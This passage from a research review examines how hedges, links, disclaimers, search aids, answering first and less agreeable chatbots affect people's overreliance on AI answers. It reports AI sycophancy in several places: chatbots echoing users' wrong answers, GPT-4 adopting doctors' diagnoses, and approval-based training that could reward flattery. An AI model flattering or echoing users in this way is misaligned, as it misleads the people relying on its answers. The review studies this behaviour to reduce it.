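None of these trials tested whether the effect of a hedge depends on whether the reply agrees with the person's first answer. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer unaided, so they did not ask for a first answer. Steyvers, Spatharioti and Villavicencio and their respective colleagues did not record first answers either. Wolczynski and colleagues did, but on the last two decisions their AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice. The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest. It varied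 the AI's tone and recorded people's beliefs beforehand, but half of its statements were opinions with no right answer. A suitable test would ask people for an answer and how sure they are, show them a reply that agrees or disagrees, with or without a hedge, and compare how far their confidence moves in each case.

Experts should gain more from hedges than beginners, because they have better answers of their own to fall back on. If the user in the worked example got 85% of the hedged questions right alone, well-placed hedges would raise their total from 80 to between 90 and 91, and even random ones would raise it to between 81 and 82. But there is little evidence on this. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it. Wolczynski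 and colleagues also relied on self-ratings, and in their data, people's actual performance before seeing the advice did not explain who reacted well to silence. A trial that gave the same hedged answers to tested specialists and to beginners would be much more informative.

### The costs of hedging

The most direct drawback of showing uncertainty is that people reject right answers. In Kim's trial, an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered participants' accuracy from about 95% to 83%. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses. This problem grows as chatbots improve, because a larger share of their answers will be right, and hedges could wrongly cast doubt on them.

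Hedges may also lose their effect over time. Kim's participants answered eight questions in about 20 minutes, and those in Spatharioti's second experiment made three choices, so neither trial could show whether people stop noticing hedges after months of use. Some research on medical software suggests they might. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, clinicians accept far fewer of a system's recommendations when it produces a great many. Users may also come to see hedges as a formality. Most of Kim's participants thought the chatbot hedged because it couldn't find a good answer, but a few thought it was avoiding legal responsibility or trying to seem human. Hedges would indeed be a formality if a chatbot added them to every answer, since users couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong.

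Finally, people may prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. First-person hedges improved accuracy the most in Kim's trial, but they were the only kind that made people less willing to use the chatbot, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant called it "very non-committal". In Spatharioti's second experiment, people rated the highlighted versions slightly lower than the plain one, but the difference wasn't significant. A company that trains or selects its models by users' approval could therefore end up removing hedges that help people, just as it could reward flattery.

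Confident mistakes can also reduce users' trust in a company. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was right, trust fell most among those who had seen a wrong answer marked as high confidence. This gives companies a reason to show uncertainty honestly, but the reason is weak if most users never find out that an answer was wrong.

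## Trials of sources, disclaimers and help with checking

A user who doubts an answer still has to find out whether it is right. Designers have tried to help by adding explanations, links and search results, by reminding users to check, and by asking them to answer the question themselves first. Some of these changes reduce overreliance, but others mainly make the answer look more trustworthy.

### Explanations and links

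Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They accepted 33 of ChatGPT's 34 correct initial answers and 9 of its 13 incorrect ones. Participants then retried the same questions with suggestions for challenging ChatGPT, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

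Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of these cases they had checked its sources. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer spotted the mistake after looking at the sources.

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two options. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave prepared answers, half of them wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

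| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). Chatbots usually explain their answers, so it is more practical to compare explanations with and without links. Adding links to an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and hardly affected agreement with right ones.

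Links alone gave the highest accuracy because Theta was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate chatbot, they would do best with both links and an explanation once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with links alone.

When Theta gave no explanation or links, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what people would have guessed anyway. Some of the apparent overreliance therefore probably reflected prior beliefs, but the researchers did not record participants' initial answers.

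Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% for those who had none. People who open links may be more careful in general, which could explain part of this difference. They still usually answered wrongly, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. For answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

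Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could notice this contradiction without outside knowledge, because 213 is about half of 430. Participants still accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may have had other causes. The other experiment with a chatbot called Theta found no reliable effect of inconsistencies on accuracy.

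Links in real products may help less. DesignRush's *Google's AI Overviews Are Now a Legal and UX Problem* reports a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits in which Google showed an AI summary. It also cites an analysis by The New York Times and the company Oumi, which found that 56% of the correct summaries in February 2026 linked to sources that did not fully support them. A user who did click might therefore reject a correct answer.

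### Search results beside the answer

Some chatbots show web search results with their answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of a language model's answers, some of which contained errors. One group saw a fixed set of search results with each answer, another ran its own searches, and a third had no search results.

Both kinds of search made people rate false content as less accurate and think less of the model. Only people who ran their own searches also rated true content as more accurate, and they were more confident in their ratings. Searching for themselves may have let them look up the detail they doubted. The conditions were favourable, however, because about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

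Less clear results may merely reassure people. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people four yes-or-no health questions. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence, then used a search engine, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, or both, and answered again.

| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after |
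|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (No) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (No) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (Yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (Yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |

Confidence rose on all four questions, but accuracy rose only where the right answer was yes. Many participants had guessed correctly that antioxidants and traction don't help, but what they found persuaded them otherwise. They were easily persuaded because they had hardly any confidence in their first answers.

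Confidence may also have affected how people checked. Participants who used only the chatbot had been more confident beforehand than those who used both tools (3.5 out of 7 against 2.2), although they were not noticeably more likely to be right. They almost never tried to verify the chatbot's answers. With only 22 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people may be least likely to check when they already have a firm belief.

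Another small study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, showed 15 people ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first without and then with Google search results. Participants tended to view right and wrong answers favourably when they had the search results. But only two of the answers were wrong, far too few to estimate how often search results make people accept errors.

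### Disclaimers and intentions to check

Disclaimers are easy to add, but they appear beside both right and wrong answers. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) studied whether disclaimers and cited sources make people want to check an answer. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly combine features to create many versions of something, then work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

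The participants were 1,417 Germans, and the answers concerned the 2024 European elections. The researchers varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic and whether the content was true, which gave 108 possible combinations. Because these features varied independently, the others balanced out when the researchers compared answers with and without a disclaimer.

Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. The content of the answer mattered more, and people were more likely to choose to verify it if they already doubted its accuracy. A wrong answer that fits a user's prior belief raises little doubt, so a disclaimer is unlikely to make that user check it.

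Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour because saying that one would check takes no effort. They also don't show whether the person would look in the right place or recognise an error, and asking about verification may remind people to think about it. Stated intentions are more useful for comparing features, since people who exaggerate how much they check probably do so for every version of an answer. The lack of a detectable benefit from disclaimers is therefore informative, especially as people only had to say they would check.

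Disclaimers also seem to have little effect on how credible people find an answer. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people saw AI-written scientific texts. These ratings don't show whether people would have acted on the information.

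### Learning how to search

Searching online can make people's judgement worse if it leads them to unreliable pages. Aslett and colleagues found in five studies that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles could become more likely to believe them. They suggested that people copied terms from the article that reliable sites seldom use, so their searches mostly returned pages repeating the false claim.

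*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) examined 765 queries from one of these studies. People who ended up believing a false article used more words from its headline in their queries. Those who recognised it as false made more queries on average (1.8 against 1.5) and found sites with higher reliability ratings. People who were sceptical from the start may have been more likely to use their own words and keep looking, so this doesn't prove that better searching led them to the truth.

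The researchers then tested short tips with 200 people, each of whom used a search engine to evaluate one recent article. Four groups each saw a different tip above their search results: use your own words, read the article's first paragraph before searching, read all the search results before writing a query, or make several queries. None of the tips significantly improved the reliability of the sites people found.

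In the group told to read all the results, 78% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of people who saw no tip and 51% to 57% in the other three groups. Elsweiler and colleagues consider this tip the most promising, but did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. With about 40 people per group, the best of four tips could easily do this well by chance. All the articles were misleading, so a tip that made people distrust everything would also have looked successful.

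Users who paste a chatbot's wording into a search engine may have the same problem as people who search with a copied headline. Rephrasing the claim as a neutral question seems sensible, though this experiment did not test that on chatbot answers.

### An assistant that gives advice instead of answers

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested an assistant that asked users questions and suggested ways to evaluate claims, such as seeing what other websites say about a source, but would not answer the user's own question. Each of the 261 participants had to answer a health question about antioxidants, traction or melatonin.

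One group had an ordinary search engine. A second group also saw an AI summary above the results. The researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer if people searched for the question directly. A third group had the same misleading summary and the assistant.

| Group | Opened at least one search result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 85.2% | 65.9% |
| Search engine and misleading summary | 64.2% | 43.2% |
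| Search engine, misleading summary and assistant | 42.4% | 52.2% |

The misleading summary significantly reduced accuracy compared with ordinary search. The assistant may have reduced this effect, but a difference of 9 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. People with the assistant were still 14 points less accurate than those with ordinary search. Bink and colleagues write that the assistant group performed as well as the search group, but the difference missed significance only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests (p = 0.043, with a threshold of 0.0125).

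Using the assistant seems to have left people less time to search. Nearly everyone who had it used it, usually before searching, and conversations lasted three minutes on average in a study designed to take seven. Across all groups, people who opened a search result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, though this may be partly because more careful people were more likely to open results. The assistant's advice to consult other sources was unlikely to help people who didn't follow it.

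Some participants said the assistant had made them think. Others found it tedious, and one complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". People also preferred results where the answer was yes. When the preview of the first result they clicked had a clear yes or no answer, that answer was yes 97% of the time, although yes made up only about two thirds of the clear answers in previews. General advice about sources may not correct this preference. An assistant could instead ask users to find the best evidence for the opposite answer, much as Recchia and colleagues showed people arguments for both options.

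### Answering before seeing the chatbot's answer

Another approach is to have users write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Users can then see whether the chatbot has changed their mind. Without a written answer, they may believe in hindsight that they had agreed with the chatbot all along.

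Suppose a user is right on 70 of 100 two-option questions and the chatbot is right on 80, with independent errors. In 14 of the chatbot's 20 mistakes, it will contradict the user's correct first answer, which gives the user a reason to check. In the other 6, it will give the same wrong answer as the user. Writing down an answer before seeing the chatbot's does nothing to expose those 6 errors, and may entrench them because the chatbot then agrees with what the user wrote.

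Writing down their own answer helps users much less if they show it to a sycophantic chatbot. If the chatbot echoes the user half the time, as in an earlier example, it will make 25 mistakes, of which only 7 will contradict the user and 18 will confirm the user's wrong answer. Users are therefore better off not showing the chatbot their answer.

*Check My Work?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, fell by up to 15 percentage points when a simulated student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right one.

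The same problem appeared in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which tested 70 doctors. A customised version of GPT-4 analysed written cases either before or after the doctor did, then compared its analysis with the doctor's and criticised the suggested diagnoses. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before using the AI and 82% after seeing its analysis. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant.

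GPT-4 was meant to analyse each case independently, but doctors who went first gave it their conclusions along with the case. GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases where GPT-4 went first. Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the doctor was right. A better design would hide the doctor's answer until GPT-4 had finished its own analysis.

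Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first (p = 0.026). Those who answered first may have held on to their own ideas too firmly. But GPT-4 alone scored 87% on average, so following it was usually a good idea. The researchers planted no errors, and the trial can't show whether answering first would have protected doctors from bad advice.

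People who are more confident in their first answer are less likely to switch to an AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching were 42% lower, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should therefore help people whose confidence is well founded and harm those who are confidently wrong. Everyone in the study wrote down a first answer, so the analysis can't show whether doing so made people less willing to switch.

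Trials of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding information or making people commit to an answer first has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

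Another obstacle is that people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that hints helped when they narrowed a long text down to something specific that people could check. Sending users to the relevant sentence of a source may therefore work better than giving them links and a reminder to be careful.

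### Making the chatbot less agreeable

Developers can also change the model so that it stops confirming users' mistakes. The best evidence that this improves people's work is Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, in which students did much better with the critical chatbot than with the agreeable one. When the researchers compared the two chatbots' replies to questions containing a misconception, the critical one was more accurate in 68% of cases and the agreeable one in 23%. On open questions, the figures were 52.5% and 45%, not a significant difference. This supports the earlier suggestion to start with an open question.

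Naveed and Fain tried a more realistic change, without a helper that knew the solutions. They instructed a model to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. But neither their policy discussions nor their e-mail task tested whether people became better at answering factual questions. Luettgau and colleagues did test this in their political knowledge experiments, and found that a sycophantic GPT-4o made no measurable difference.

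A less agreeable chatbot should weaken the influence of users' prior beliefs, whether right or wrong. It will correct more false beliefs, but when it makes a mistake, it may also persuade users to give up true ones. A user who remembers the right answer but can't explain why it is right would have no new evidence to offer the chatbot. A good test would be to plant errors in the replies of an agreeable chatbot and a firm one, and count how often each misled people who had started with the right answer.

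### How the designs compare

The table shows the strongest available comparison for each design. The figures for explanations and links only approximate reliance, because people may already have agreed with Theta on the questions used.

| Design | What it changes | Overreliance | Underreliance | Effort for the user | Prior belief measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Gives reasons for the answer | Rose from 78% to 83% | Fell from 33% to 22% | Low | No |
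| Links added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Gives the user pages to check | Fell from 83% to 77% | Fell slightly, from 22% to 20% | Low, unless the user reads the pages | No |
| User's own web search (Nahar and colleagues) | Gives the user independent evidence | Probably fell, as ratings of false content did | Probably fell, as ratings of true content rose | Moderate | No |
| Disclaimer (Knor and colleagues; Greussing and colleagues) | Reminds the user that the AI may be wrong | Not measured; no detectable benefit for intentions or credibility | Not measured | Very low | Attitudes or doubts, but not a first answer |
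| Search tips (Elsweiler and colleagues) | Suggests a better way to search | No clear effect | Not measured | Low to moderate | No |
| Advice on evaluating claims (Bink and colleagues) | Prompts the user to question sources | No clear effect | Not measured | About three minutes | Familiarity with the topic only |
| Answering first (Everett and colleagues; *AI Watchdog*) | Has the user decide before seeing the AI's answer | Mixed results | Unclear; may rise among confident users | High | Yes, in the trial with doctors |
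| Less agreeable chatbot (Bo and colleagues) | Stops the chatbot supporting false beliefs | Fell from 47% to 3% of students' work | Not established | Low | Yes |

Recording participants' own answers before they see the AI's would show how much of the agreement in these trials came from relying on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measuring how often people then switch to the AI's answer and how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. Ideally, a random half of the participants would give no first answer, in case giving one changes how people respond.
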